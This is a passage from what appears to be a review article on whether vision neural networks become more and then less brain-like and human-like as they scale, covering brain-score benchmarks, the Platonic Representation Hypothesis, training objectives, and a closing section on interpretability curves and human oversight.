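All three models predict V1 equally well. Model A fails the pattern test because it predicts the face area as well as it predicts V1. Model B gets a perfect score even though it predicts all three areas almost equally well, because a correlation does not depend on how large the differences are. The test can therefore rule models out, but passing it does not prove that a model works like the brain.

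A similarity score also depends on what the animals or people are doing when their responses are measured. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* found that models predicted IT responses better when monkeys simply looked at images than when they performed a task. The difference was greater 170 to 200 milliseconds after the image appeared than at 70 to 100 milliseconds. Yet the responses during the task better predicted which images the monkeys would recognise correctly. A benchmark based on passive viewing may therefore miss part of what the brain does when it recognises objects.

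### High scores without training

Some untrained networks already predict brain activity well. This complicates the usual interpretation of the convergence phase, which is that networks become more like the brain as they learn to recognise objects.

Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner (2025) studied untrained networks in a paper that SciTechDaily identifies as *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo*. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, they built convolutional networks, transformers and fully connected networks (in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer). They gave the networks random weights, greatly increased the number of features in the last layer, and then fitted linear mappings to recordings from macaque V4 and IT and to human brain scans.

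Adding features helped the convolutional networks far more than it helped the other designs. Some of the widest convolutional networks predicted responses in macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex about as well as a trained AlexNet. In humans, they predicted responses in early visual areas nearly as well as AlexNet, but reached only about 70% of its performance in higher areas.

Two further tests showed what the convolutional networks' scores depended on. When the researchers removed the step that sets negative values to zero, scores dropped sharply and extra features no longer helped. Scrambling the pixels, so that each filter covered scattered points instead of a patch of the image, also lowered the scores and reduced the benefit of extra features.

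These networks were poor at recognising things. A simple classifier using the best network's features was far worse at naming scenes than one using AlexNet's. So a network can predict neural responses well without being highly capable.

The untrained networks match the early AlexNet, which does not show that training is unnecessary, although SciTechDaily describes them as rivals to systems trained on millions or billions of images. In a doctoral thesis, Farahat (2025) found that random convolutional networks predict early visual areas well but late ones poorly. This finding agrees better with the human scans than with the macaque IT results.

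*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* reports that some random networks score higher than trained classifiers, both with regression and with RSA. However, an automated search had selected the random networks' designs for high brain scores, so brain data shaped these networks even though they never learned from images.

#### Training can raise one score and lower another

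*Untrained CNNs Match Backpropagation at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) compared untrained and trained versions of the same five-layer network with brain scans of three people who viewed 720 pictures. Ordinary training raised the network's accuracy on a simple ten-category task from 10% to 82%, but its correlation with V1 fell from 0.076 to 0.034. Its correlation with the lateral occipital complex, an area involved in recognising objects, rose from −0.005 to 0.012.

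These correlations are tiny, and one participant's scans showed almost no match with any version of the network. But the opposite trends show why an average over brain areas can mislead. If the later areas improve first and the loss in V1 then outweighs their gains, the average will peak even though neither V1 nor the later areas peak.

Leutenegger also found that picking the best-matching layer can give odd results. In several versions, the first fully connected layer, which comes near the end of the network, matched V1 best. Larger networks usually have more layers, so picking the best one may raise their scores. *Only Brains Align with Brains* chose the layer with one set of images and scored it with another, which at least prevents lucky matches from raising the final score.

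### What a decisive test would need

Existing models differ in so many ways that a decisive test of the inverted U would require training new ones. Researchers would first train a series of models with the same design, increasing only their size. In further series, they would hold size fixed and vary either the amount of training data or the objective. They would then repeat the experiment with another design. Each series should include an untrained network and extend well beyond 70% ImageNet accuracy, the proposed turning point.

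Gokce and Schrimpf's networks already meet many of these needs, so a first step that would take little work is to fit their individual IT scores with a curve that can turn downward. A parabola that fits better than a straight line would not be enough to show an inverted U, because it can also fit better when scores only level off. Researchers could instead locate a possible peak using half of the models, then check in the other half whether scores rise before that point and fall after it.

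The test also needs enough models. With a standard deviation of 0.03, as in the earlier example, detecting a true drop of 0.02 between two levels of accuracy would take about 36 independent models at each level. That assumes an 80% chance of detecting the drop and the usual 5% false-alarm rate.

The test images should be numerous and varied, and some should be unlike the images used to fit the mapping. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution* tested 38 networks this way, using V4 responses to objects on natural backgrounds and to abstract computer-generated patterns. Avitan and Golan also recommend choosing images on which the models disagree. In *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered images along the directions that a model uses to predict a neuron. This can expose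 differences between models with similar scores on natural images.

Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, suggest comparing models to brains with the same kind of mapping needed to match one animal's brain to another's. Under a stricter mapping, real brains would fail to match each other, and under a looser one, models that differ from brains would still match them. Researchers should apply the mapping in both directions between model and brain, and report each brain area separately. They should also run the behavioural tests on the same networks, so that a difference between the brain and behavioural scores cannot come from a difference in the models.

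Before collecting any brain data, researchers could test the procedure with Avitan and Golan's method. They would generate artificial brain responses from a network with 85% ImageNet accuracy, add realistic noise, and run the analysis on the other networks. If the curve still peaked near 70% accuracy, the peak would be a product of the analysis. They could repeat this with networks of other accuracies to learn how far the estimated turning point tends to be from the true one.

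Real recordings would strongly support the inverted U if, in several separately trained series of models, scores fell once the models passed a similar accuracy, both for predicting neurons from models and for predicting models from neurons. If the usual score, which measures how well models predict neurons, levelled off while neurons became worse at predicting the models, the models would be adding features that the brain lacks. Current benchmarks would show only the plateau.

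## Why models might converge with human vision and then part from it

In the inverted-U account, training first makes networks more human-like and later less so. The two phases may have different causes. The leading explanation for the rise is that people and networks learn about the same world. Proposed causes of the fall include cues that people do not use, training objectives, and long training on the same images. A network usually gains something from adding features the brain lacks, such as a lower training error.

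### A shared picture of the world

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that capable networks approach a single representation of the world, whatever their design, data or training method. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and captions are like the shadows, and a network that learns enough from either should form the same representation of the real things they depict.

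"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes three reasons why models might converge as they scale. First, each extra task rules out some representations, so few remain that work for many tasks. Second, larger networks can get closer to the best solution, so they are more likely to reach the same one. Third, networks tend towards simple solutions, which limits the number of ways a very large network will fit the same data.

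"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" tested for convergence by comparing 78 vision models. For each image, the researchers listed its nearest neighbours, the images that a model represents as most similar to it, then measured how much two models' lists overlapped. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks agreed with one another more than weak models did. Better language models also agreed more with vision models when the language models were given captions and the vision models were given the matching pictures. But the overlap between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten per image.

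Huh and colleagues also show mathematically why pictures and text could lead to the same representation. Many self-supervised networks learn to tell things that occur together from things that do not. In an idealised case, such a network's similarity between a and b becomes, up to a constant,

K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. Suppose dogs appear in 10% of scenes, leashes in 2%, and both in 1%. The ratio is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.02) = 5, so the similarity is log 5, or 1.61. Captions that mention every dog and leash would give the same number.

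The proof requires each observation to preserve all the information about the scene, but real captions omit some. If writers leave out half of the leashes attached to dogs, leashes appear in 1.5% of captions and both appear in 0.5%. The ratio drops to 3.3 and the similarity to 1.20. Huh and colleagues suggest that when one source carries less information than another, the agreement between their representations has an upper limit.

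People learn from the same world as models, so the hypothesis should apply to them too. *The Platonic Brain* (2026), which studies networks trained on brain-wave recordings, says explicitly that more capable models should align more closely with the human brain. But human eyes miss detail that a camera records, so the upper limit applies here as well. The hypothesis therefore predicts that alignment will rise and then level off. It predicts a fall only for narrow tasks, where Huh and colleagues accept that shortcuts may work better than an accurate representation of the world.

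### Which parts of the representation converge

Later studies disagree about how much models' representations converge. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike, partly because researchers report the best match among many pairs of layers. After a correction based on randomly paired inputs, the trend with size largely disappeared for measures that compare a whole set of images at once, but it remained for measures that compare each image's nearest neighbours.

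In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues proposed a different dividing line. They compared 12 language models with 17 vision models, or 204 pairs, on 1,024 captioned images. They measured agreement by nearest neighbours and by the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the images. Two models agree on the second measure when their trees link the same pairs of images. Agreement on both measures generally rose with model size, which suggested that models converge on the overall structure of the collection.

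Requiring the distances to match as well weakened the result. You and colleagues gave each shared link the weight

w = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ)

where d₁ and d₂ are its rescaled lengths in the two models and τ sets how much mismatch to tolerate. For a link 10% longer in one model than in the other, w is 0.91 at τ = 1 and 0.39 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.1, agreement dropped to 39% of its original level for nearest neighbours and 35% for trees. Some drop was inevitable, since a stricter rule always lowers the score. The more important result is that the rise with model size also became flatter. Models seem to converge on which images belong together, but much less on exactly how far apart they are.

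*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) weakened the claim about whole collections. The spanning tree always links an image to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues calculated that these links make up about 88% of the links two models share. The tree measure therefore mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour measure. The remaining shared links exceeded chance but showed no established trend with size. Shi and colleagues also found that the correction used in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* can remove a real trend, so whether models converge beyond nearest neighbours is still an open question.

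Models may also be similar in how their representations affect their outputs. For each word, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) found the direction in a model's representation that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation approximately matched these directions between language and vision models. Adding a rotated direction from a text-only model to the representation of part of an image changed which object a vision-language model reported in that part. A rotation preserves the distances between directions, so models may be more similar in how their representations affect the words they produce than in the distances between their representations of images.

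None of these comparisons includes people. If people and models also converged on which images belong together, odd-one-out accuracy should rise with capability, because it depends only on which pair of images is closest. But accuracy barely rose with capability among the networks that Muttenthaler and colleagues tested in 2022.

### Features that many models share

Agreement between models may still help to identify their human-like features. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, published in May 2026, broke the representations of 162 models into 50 dimensions each and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models. People then looked at the images that scored highest on a sample of the dimensions. They found no clear theme in 78% of the least shared dimensions and 4% of the most shared. The most shared dimensions usually grouped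 objects by meaning, for example as animals or food.

Models with more widely shared dimensions also predicted activity in macaque IT better (correlation 0.74) and matched more human odd-one-out choices (0.76). These correlations may be partly due to one unusual group, 25 versions of ResNet-50 trained on specialised tasks, whose dimensions were rarely shared. Comparing dimensions within each model avoids this problem. The more widely shared half of a model's dimensions matched 42% of human choices on average, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing.

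The study offers little support for the idea that scale drives convergence. How widely a model's dimensions were shared had almost no correlation with its ImageNet accuracy (−0.04) or number of parameters (0.08). Additional AligNet training on human-like similarities made the dimensions more widely shared in eight of nine models. But those models all learned from the same teacher, also a vision model, so they may have become more like a typical model as well as more like people.

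*Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* did find a link with accuracy. It proposes that accuracy, agreement between models and agreement with the brain are all related to local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways an image's close neighbours differ from it. This dimension was lower in more accurate models, and fell as models and training sets grew. That fits the idea that networks tend towards simple solutions, but the evidence is correlational. The paper also measured agreement differently from the previous study, by fitting a mapping from one model to another, which can find shared information even when the models organise it differently.

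### Why agreement between models is not enough

Models can agree with one another because they learned the same things about the world or because they learned the same shortcuts. Many train on similar photographs with similar objectives. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to build human-like systems, and this aim could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

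A simple hypothetical calculation shows how agreement between vision models could keep rising while their agreement with people falls. Let w be the share of variation in each model's representation that comes from structure people also represent, and s the share that comes from cues that all the models use but people don't. The rest is unique to each model. The correlation between two models is then w + s. If the structure shared with people accounts for 60% of the variation in people's representations, the correlation between a model and a person is √(0.6w).

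| Stage | w | s | Correlation between models | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Late | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.46 |

The models become steadily more alike, while their correlation with people rises and then falls. Models can therefore keep growing more similar to each other even as they become less like people.

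Real models show a similar separation. Qian and colleagues found that ImageNet models resembled one another about as much as the two monkeys resembled each other, but resembled the monkeys much less. Networks with adversarial training were much more alike but no more like the monkeys. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) compared 16 convolutional networks with people and found that the networks' errors matched one another more closely than people's errors did. More accurate networks made more human-like errors on silhouettes but less human-like errors on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

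This pattern is not universal, since the 17 robust networks that Reznik and colleagues tested agreed with one another no more often than they agreed with people.

### Cues that people do not use

Backgrounds, textures and fine detail can all help a network guess the right label. If the most human-like cues are also the easiest to learn, a network would become more human-like at first and then less so as it learned other cues that further improved its accuracy. Under this explanation, removing those other cues should make the network more human-like and, if it has come to depend on them, less accurate.

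Wolff and colleagues found both effects in OpenCLIP when they blurred the images. The network did not change, so the loss of fine detail must have caused them.

A second controlled test, the neural harmonizer, gave a less pessimistic result because several networks became both more accurate and more human-like. Non-human cues can therefore raise accuracy without being necessary for it.

Neither experiment shows that larger networks depend more on such cues. The evidence for that comes from comparisons of existing models, in which the more accurate ones tend to rely on less human-like regions. To test it directly, researchers could train networks of several sizes on the same images, then remove the background or fine detail and check whether the largest networks lose the most accuracy.

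### Training that rewards fine distinctions

A standard ImageNet classifier must separate 1,000 categories, including many breeds of dog, but people often group objects more broadly. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) tested whether broader categories would make networks more human-like. They changed the number of categories and kept the images, network design and training settings the same.

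The researchers created the broad categories from the representations of an existing network, such as CLIP. They split ImageNet's images in half along the direction in which those representations varied most. Splitting the images again along the next direction gave four categories, and a third split gave eight. With eight categories, a label carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, compared with almost 10 bits for 1,000 categories. The researchers then trained new networks from scratch to predict these labels.

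Networks trained on as few as eight categories were at least as similar to human and macaque brain activity as the 1,000-category network, and clearly closer to human judgements of object similarity. The network trained on eight categories from CLIP was closer to those judgements than any ready-made model in the comparison, including CLIP itself. This eight-category network did better than the 1,000-category network for 82% of the objects. Networks trained on broad categories using only 10,000 images, about 1% of the training set, also beat the 1,000-category network trained on the full set.

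The result held for a ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, so it does not depend on one small network design.

#### What made the broad labels work

The content of the categories mattered as much as their number. When Mehta and Bonner grouped images by raw pixel values, the networks matched the brain less well than an untrained network did. When the categories were meaningful, learning to separate eight broad ones produced as good a match as learning to separate 1,000, or a better one, even though it is an easier task. This is a problem for the idea that harder tasks make networks converge on brain-like solutions.

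Labels from CLIP could also pass on what CLIP had learned from its many captioned images. To check this, Mehta and Bonner made eight categories by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. A network trained on these labels matched the 1,000-category network on human brain activity and beat it on human judgements, though it did slightly worse than the network trained on CLIP's categories. Some of the benefit therefore comes from using broad categories, and some may come from CLIP.

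The judgements came from the THINGS odd-one-out task, which usually compares very different objects and so favours a network that separates animals from vehicles. A network trained on eight categories might do much worse at judging which of three dogs looks different. The experiment shows that fine labels can make a network less human-like than broad ones, but it doesn't show that people fail to make fine distinctions.

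Huh and colleagues found similar evidence in another before-and-after comparison, where CLIP models agreed less with language models after further training to classify ImageNet images. But fine distinctions cannot explain every difference between models. CLIP is trained to tell individual images apart, which is an even finer distinction than telling categories apart, yet image-text models did better than ImageNet classifiers in the 2022 odd-one-out comparison. Fine distinctions also don't fully explain the decline on small distortions, since reducing the number of categories to 50 only narrowed the gap that Kumar and colleagues found.

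### Between classifying images and modelling them

*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, also from May 2026, altered the objective without changing the labels, by changing how much the network had to learn about the images themselves. A discriminative network learns only which category an image belongs to, while a generative one learns which images are likely to occur, so it has to represent much that a classifier could ignore.

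The study used joint energy-based models, which do both with the same outputs. For an image x, the network gives each category y a score f_y(x). The probability of a category is

p(y | x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

which is the usual formula for a classifier. The model also treats the sum in the denominator as a measure of how likely the image is, so p(x) is proportional to Σ_k exp(f_k(x)). Training maximises

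(1 − α) log p(y | x) + α r log p(x)

averaged over the training images. The factor r keeps the two parts at a comparable strength. At α = 0 the network only classifies, and at α = 1 it only models images. The researchers trained eleven versions between these extremes and compared them with people on six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Reported best α |
|---|---|
| Image regions that matter to people (ClickMe) | about 0.3 |
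| How glossy a surface looks | 0.5 |
| Small image distortions (BAPPS) | 0.6 |
| Errors on altered photographs | about 0.5–0.6 |
| Shape or texture | about 0.5–0.6 |
| How uncertain people are about a label | 0.8 |

The best value lay between the extremes on all six. This inverted U comes from varying the training objective, not scale, so it cannot show that larger or more capable models become less human-like.

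The peak for shape and texture is the least convincing, since shape bias itself kept rising as α increased. The study leaves α = 1 out of its detailed analysis because a network that never learns to classify gives unreliable answers. It defines the best α as the one that brings the network closest to people on the benchmark's measures, so a drop in accuracy at high α may have produced the intermediate peak.

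The gloss test shows why it matters to compare networks of the same design. Storrs, Anderson and Fleming reported in 2021 that a generative network predicted human judgements of gloss better than a classifier did, but the two networks had different designs. When the design was the same, pure classification predicted those judgements better than pure image modelling, and a mixture of the two did best. Large image generators such as Imagen still matched human errors more closely than any of the mixtures did, perhaps because their training was much broader.

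The best mixture varied by task, with α ranging from 0.3 to 0.8. The study suggests that tasks about categories benefit from more classification and tasks about the image itself benefit from more modelling, but this explanation came after the results.

### Longer training on the same images

Repeated training could make a network less human-like by tuning it to details that matter only for the last few difficult images. If so, a single network's similarity to human vision should peak partway through training, as Kumar and colleagues found for small distortions.

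Either the repeated images or the larger number of weight updates could have caused the fall in that experiment. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues' comparison of vision transformers suggests that the length of training may matter more than repetition, because showing each image a tenth as often made little difference when the total number shown stayed the same. Their comparison used ready-made models, so a controlled experiment would be more convincing.

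*Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026) seemed to show that models' alignment with the brain declines too. It trained small networks for 40 passes through the same 8,000 images and, at eight points, compared them with brain scans of three people. The training images were 32 by 32 pixels, but the test images were 224 by 224.

*Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model-Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026) tracked a network's correlation with V1 during training with backpropagation, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights. On test images larger than the training images, the correlation fell from 0.053 to 0.012 in the first pass, then recovered to 0.023. On images of the training size, it ended almost exactly where it started, so the apparent loss of brain-likeness came from testing the network on images of an unfamiliar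 size. Networks trained with two less common learning rules lost some alignment even at the training size.

Kumar and colleagues' result does not have this flaw, because they trained their networks on images the same size as the test patches. But their result concerns small distortions. For brain activity, nobody has shown a comparable peak during ordinary training that remains after checking the effect of image size, and DINOv3's predictions improved as training continued.

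### Two ways to learn well

The explanations so far are reasons why models might become less human-like. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, suggest why this need not make them perform worse. They argue that models very similar to people and models very different from them can both learn new categories from a few examples, while those in between do worse.

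Their theory imagines a teacher who describes a new object by answering questions such as "Is it more like a cat than a car?" The student places the object using these answers. If the student's representation gives the opposite answer with probability ε, each answer carries

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information. The number of answers needed for each useful bit is at least 1/C.

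| Answers on which teacher and student disagree | Useful bits per answer | Answers needed per useful bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 70% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |

A student who disagrees with the teacher 90% of the time can reverse every answer and learn as well as one who disagrees 10% of the time. At 50% disagreement, the answers contain no information.

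Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 human similarity judgements and tested how well each model learned new categories from 1 to 80 examples. The most human-like models learned best, but the least human-like did better than those in the middle. BEiT models, for example, had very low human alignment but learned well. The relationship remained after the researchers adjusted for ImageNet accuracy.

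A similar pattern appeared on drawings, toys and other unusual versions of familiar objects. The five models most aligned with humans by one measure averaged 61.6% accuracy, compared with 51.3% for the five least aligned and 39.2% for the five closest to average alignment.

The experiment matches the theory less closely than it appears to. In the theory, a student is very different only if it systematically reverses the teacher's judgements, whereas the experiment counts a model as very different if it is much less human-like than the average model. A model whose similarities were unrelated to people's would give opposite answers about half the time, which is the worst case in the theory. Models such as BEiT may do well simply because they learned useful features that human similarity judgements do not capture.

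Human alignment also accounted for only about 20% of the variation in how well models learned from one example per category. The link was weaker for pictures of clothing and weakest for handwritten digits, which look least like the photographs used to measure alignment.

The data show that a model does not need to resemble people to learn well. Models can therefore become more capable without becoming more human-like, because engineers who select for performance would keep capable models whether or not they resemble people. On a graph of human alignment against capability, this would look more like a fork than a single falling curve, with some highly capable models near people and others far away. Equally accurate models vary widely in error consistency on silhouettes, which fits this picture.

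It also makes a gradual decline harder to explain. A model that slowly became less human-like would have to pass through intermediate levels of human-likeness, where models learn worst. New designs and training methods could produce models that start below that range, so a decline across generations may reflect changes in how models are built more than changes in their size.

### Which causes have experimental support

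The causes differ in how directly researchers have tested them:

| Possible cause | Predicted effect on human alignment | Best evidence | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared picture of the world | Rise, then plateau | More capable models agree more with one another | Correlation |
| Cues people do not use | Fall | Blurred images and training on human maps | Controlled experiments |
| Fine distinctions | Fall | Mehta and Bonner's broad categories | Controlled experiment |
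| Too much classifying or too much image modelling | Peak between the two | *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* | Controlled experiment |
| Long training on the same images | Rise, then fall | Kumar and colleagues' scores during training | Controlled experiment for distortions, correlation elsewhere |
| Success without resembling people | Fork | Sucholutsky and Griffiths's 491 models | Correlation, with a partly matching theory |

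The initial rise in alignment has better evidence behind it than the usual explanation, which is that models and humans come to share a picture of the world. Gokce and Schrimpf, as well as Raugel and colleagues, trained networks that differed in size or data and found that scale can increase human alignment. A shared picture would explain their results, but so would other theories, such as that networks simply learn more of the features that recognition requires.

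Controlled experiments have identified possible causes of the fall in alignment. Fine detail, narrow labels and the wrong mixture of objectives can each make a network less human-like, but the experiments do not show that any of these effects strengthens with scale. Mehta and Bonner could test this for narrow labels by training one design at several sizes, with both eight and 1,000 categories. If human alignment fell with size only in the networks trained on 1,000 categories, fine distinctions would explain the divergence. An equal fall in both sets of networks would mean that something else was the cause.

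## What convergence and divergence would mean for human oversight

Three years before Kumar and colleagues reported an inverted U for small distortions, Chris Olah was using a curve that also falls at the end to think about AI safety. Evan Hubinger described the curve in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) after long discussions with Olah, who at the time led an OpenAI team that studied the inside of neural networks. The curve plots a model's strength on the horizontal axis and its interpretability, or how well people can understand what its internal features respond to, on the vertical axis.

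Very simple models, such as linear regression, start high on the curve because each coefficient has a plain meaning. Somewhat stronger models are much harder to interpret. Olah theorized that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused substitutes. With more capacity the concepts become clearer, and Olah had found InceptionV1, a network from 2014, easier to understand than the older AlexNet. He expected this improvement to continue until models reached about human level. Beyond that, he expected their concepts to stay clear but become increasingly alien to people.

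Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, had come to a similar view without knowing of Olah's. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an August 2019 interview, he argued that a system trained on a narrow task can use many features that work only for that task. People need features that work across everything they do, such as objects, causes and three-dimensional space, and a more broadly capable system would need them too. When the interviewers asked why such a system would not move on to better features, Shah replied that it eventually would, but only after passing through the human ones, which he called raw intuition on his part.

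Shah put the turning point later than Olah did. In his Alignment Newsletter, he guessed that systems ten times as intelligent as people would probably still use concepts people can understand, and that people could then ask those systems to help oversee stronger ones. Hubinger suggested that the fall in Olah's curve might appear only under the assumption that the human overseer works unaided. If AI helped the overseer, interpretability might keep rising or level off at a high value.

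### How much evidence the curve had

Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubted that the curve applied to language models. *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, an online post named after the dip in the curve, quotes his objection that single-layer language models are easier to understand than large ones, whereas tiny image models are very hard to understand. The post's author replied that single-layer models might come before the dip, where models are easier to understand, and that today's large models might still be in it. But almost any result would fit the curve if its defenders could decide where each model belongs after seeing the results.

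Olah joined the discussion and asked people not to take the graph too seriously. He had drawn it for a talk in about 2017 to express a vague idea that might not be true. He based the idea on informal observations of vision models. A network for reading handwritten digits was easy to understand if it had no hidden layer and very hard if it had one. Large convolutional networks trained on small images were perhaps slightly easier, AlexNet was clearly easier, and InceptionV1 was easier still. These observations cover the dip and the rise, but none of them shows a fall.

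Olah also listed other possible reasons for the rise:

- Small, easy datasets may encourage overfitting, in which a network learns accidental details of its training images. ImageNet is harder, so networks trained on it may learn more meaningful features.
- Later vision models may have less superposition, which means storing more features than there are neurons, so that one neuron responds to several unrelated things.
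- Overfitting may itself cause superposition, because features that detect very specific cases are rarely active and can easily share neurons.
- The pattern may be peculiar to vision models, or to the ones he happened to study.

He suspected a mixture of causes, with superposition the most important in language models. The cause matters because only the original theory gives a reason to expect clarity to fall near human level. A model that becomes clearer by acquiring human concepts could later outgrow them. If it becomes clearer because its features overlap less, reaching human level should make no particular difference, and better tools for separating the features could help at any size.

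Another participant suggested changing the vertical axis to the amount of a model's capability that people can explain. People may understand almost all of a tiny language model, but it can do very little. They might understand a smaller share of a large model and still be able to explain more capability in total.

### Different curves, different turning points

Olah's curve is about whether people can understand a model, while the curves in earlier sections are about how closely a model matches human perception. A feature that detects watermarks is easy to understand, even though people do not recognise animals by their watermarks. Conversely, a model could give the same answers as people using features that nobody can interpret.

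The proposed turning points are also far apart:

| What the curve measures | Proposed turning point | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement about small distortions | 20–40% ImageNet accuracy, on images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels | Kumar and colleagues' 722 networks |
| Prediction of IT neurons | About 70% ImageNet accuracy | Linsley and colleagues' trend line |
| Ease of reading features | About human level | Olah's intuition |
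| Ease of reading features | Beyond ten times human intelligence | Shah's intuition |

The two measured turning points come well before networks match people on ImageNet. If those measurements are right, and Olah's guess also holds for image classifiers, models would become easier to interpret over some range of accuracy while predicting the brain less well.

However, "human level" is ambiguous, because a network can beat people at naming ImageNet categories and still do far less than a person can. Olah and Shah were thinking about much more general systems, so a decline among accurate classifiers does not confirm the late fall Olah proposed. Shah's argument even implies that a network trained for one narrow test will use non-human features.

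The positions of the peaks also affect when overseers would notice a problem. For small distortions, the peak is at around 30% accuracy. Nobody would rely on a classifier that inaccurate, so practically every vision model in use is already past that peak. Olah and Shah, by contrast, expected the problem to arise in the future.

### Nine models at different scales

The first large test of whether scale makes vision models easier to interpret found no benefit. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) compared nine networks with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, some trained on about 1 million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million images from the web.

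The study tested 767 units, which are single outputs inside a network, such as the responses of one filter. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very little, and chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses, and 76,000 passed their quality checks.

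When the example images were real photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. The networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85% and was unrelated to these scores. Images that the researchers synthesised to activate a unit helped people less, and scores with those images may have declined as ImageNet accuracy rose. Networks whose decisions were more human-like on the model-vs-human benchmark were no easier to interpret.

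This last result went against one of the study's initial hypotheses. Training on more data can make a network's errors more human-like, so Zimmermann and colleagues thought it might also give the network features that people understand.

The 80% also overstates how well people understood the units. The two test photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least of all the ImageNet photographs used. When the researchers repeated the test for two networks with slightly less extreme photographs, scores dropped sharply. People could recognise what made a unit respond most strongly but often could not predict its more ordinary behaviour.

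The oldest network in the comparison was GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. Olah's evidence for a rise therefore ends at the network where this study begins. Both results could be correct if networks became easier to interpret up to GoogLeNet but not after it. But the study does not support Olah's expectation that the rise would continue to human level.

#### A flaw in the task

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) showed that people can do well on this task without understanding a unit. If none of the strongly activating examples makes sense but the weakly activating ones all show corn, a participant can reject the new photograph that contains corn.

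To measure the effect, they replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. People should then have been guessing, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. In the original study, people had scored 83% for the ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. Subtracting the new baselines reverses that order, leaving about 26 points for the transformer and 23 for the ResNet-50.

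A correction of this size is larger than many of the differences between the nine networks. The original scores still make a large benefit from scale unlikely, but cannot rule out a modest rise or fall.

### Where is the feature, and what is it?

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that can't be solved by eliminating a wrong option. They tested six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B were trained on labeled images. The others were the foundation models DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, all in versions about the size of ViT-B.

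To reduce the problem of superposition, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder instead of testing individual neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rebuild each representation from a few features in a large set. For most of the models, it rebuilt each image patch's representation from 38 of 7,680 features. The researchers then selected the features that mattered most when the model classified a fixed set of 559 photographs.

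For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image that activated it strongly, nine photographs that did the same, and heat maps showing where in those photographs the feature responded. The first task measured localizability. Participants looked at a new photograph and clicked where they thought the feature would respond. Let p be the share of the new heat map's pixels that are cooler than the clicked one, and let m be the share that are cooler than the map's average value. The score is

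s = 0.5 × p / m, if p is below m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

If 70% of the pixels are cooler than average and the click lands on a pixel hotter than 94% of the map, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.24 / 0.30), or 0.90. A click on a pixel of average heat scores 0.5, which the study calls chance. But random clicks would average 0.75 − 0.5m, where m is the share of pixels cooler than average, or 0.40 on this map. This gap between 0.5 and the random average is greatest for features that respond in a small area, which puts them at a disadvantage.

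The second task measured semanticity, or whether people can describe the feature. Participants wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers used a CLIP model to score each description's plausibility, based on how well it matched the relevant parts of the photographs. For a subset of features, they also measured how similar different people's descriptions were. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

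| Model | Localizability (×100) | Plausibility | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, labels | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
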